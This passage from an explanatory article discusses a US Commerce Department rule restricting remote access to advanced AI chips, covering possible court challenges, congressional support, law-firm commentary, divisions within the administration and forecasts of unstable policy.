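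The operator could also point out that the government had held for nearly twenty years that providing cloud computing was not an export, as Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the House bill would amend the 2018 Act to authorise controls on remote access, which could suggest that the Act doesn't already allow them. But the bill would also cover servers in Virginia that nobody has exported, and BIS may need new powers over those even if it doesn't need them for a shipment to Tokyo.

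It won't be easy to get a court to decide. The 2018 Act exempts BIS's export control work from most of the law on administrative procedure. The exemption allowed BIS to issue the rule without prior notice and comment, as Johnson reported, and it also removes the usual way of challenging a regulation in court. An operator would probably have to argue that BIS had gone beyond its statutory powers altogether, or raise the point when defending itself against a penalty, and few companies that need more Nvidia chips will want to do either.

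### Will Washington stick to the rule?

Most of the congressional reaction has favoured stricter controls. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the Commerce Department's rule "an important step" and said it would help protect America's lead in AI (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). ABC News reports that senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chips going to China and requiring the Commerce Department to track chips after export.

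Export-control lawyers have focused on the rule's effects and weak points. Morrison Foerster expects that some provisions, which few people anticipated, will have major consequences for many industries. The firm advises companies to consider raising concerns with BIS, directly or through trade associations.

The administration seems divided. The Commerce Department shelved its own draft rules, including one on sales to Malaysia and Thailand, before the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly criticised Commerce for being late to restrict Megaspeed. When reporters asked Trump about the tension, he said, "I understand both sides of it".

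Rhodium Group thinks the US government will most likely not commit fully to either strict or loose controls, because it fears Chinese retaliation and because influence at the White House shifts. Beijing would meanwhile continue to build up its own chip industry. Operators would have little basis for deciding whether to sign a five-year lease with a Chinese tenant, since the rules could change several times before it ended.
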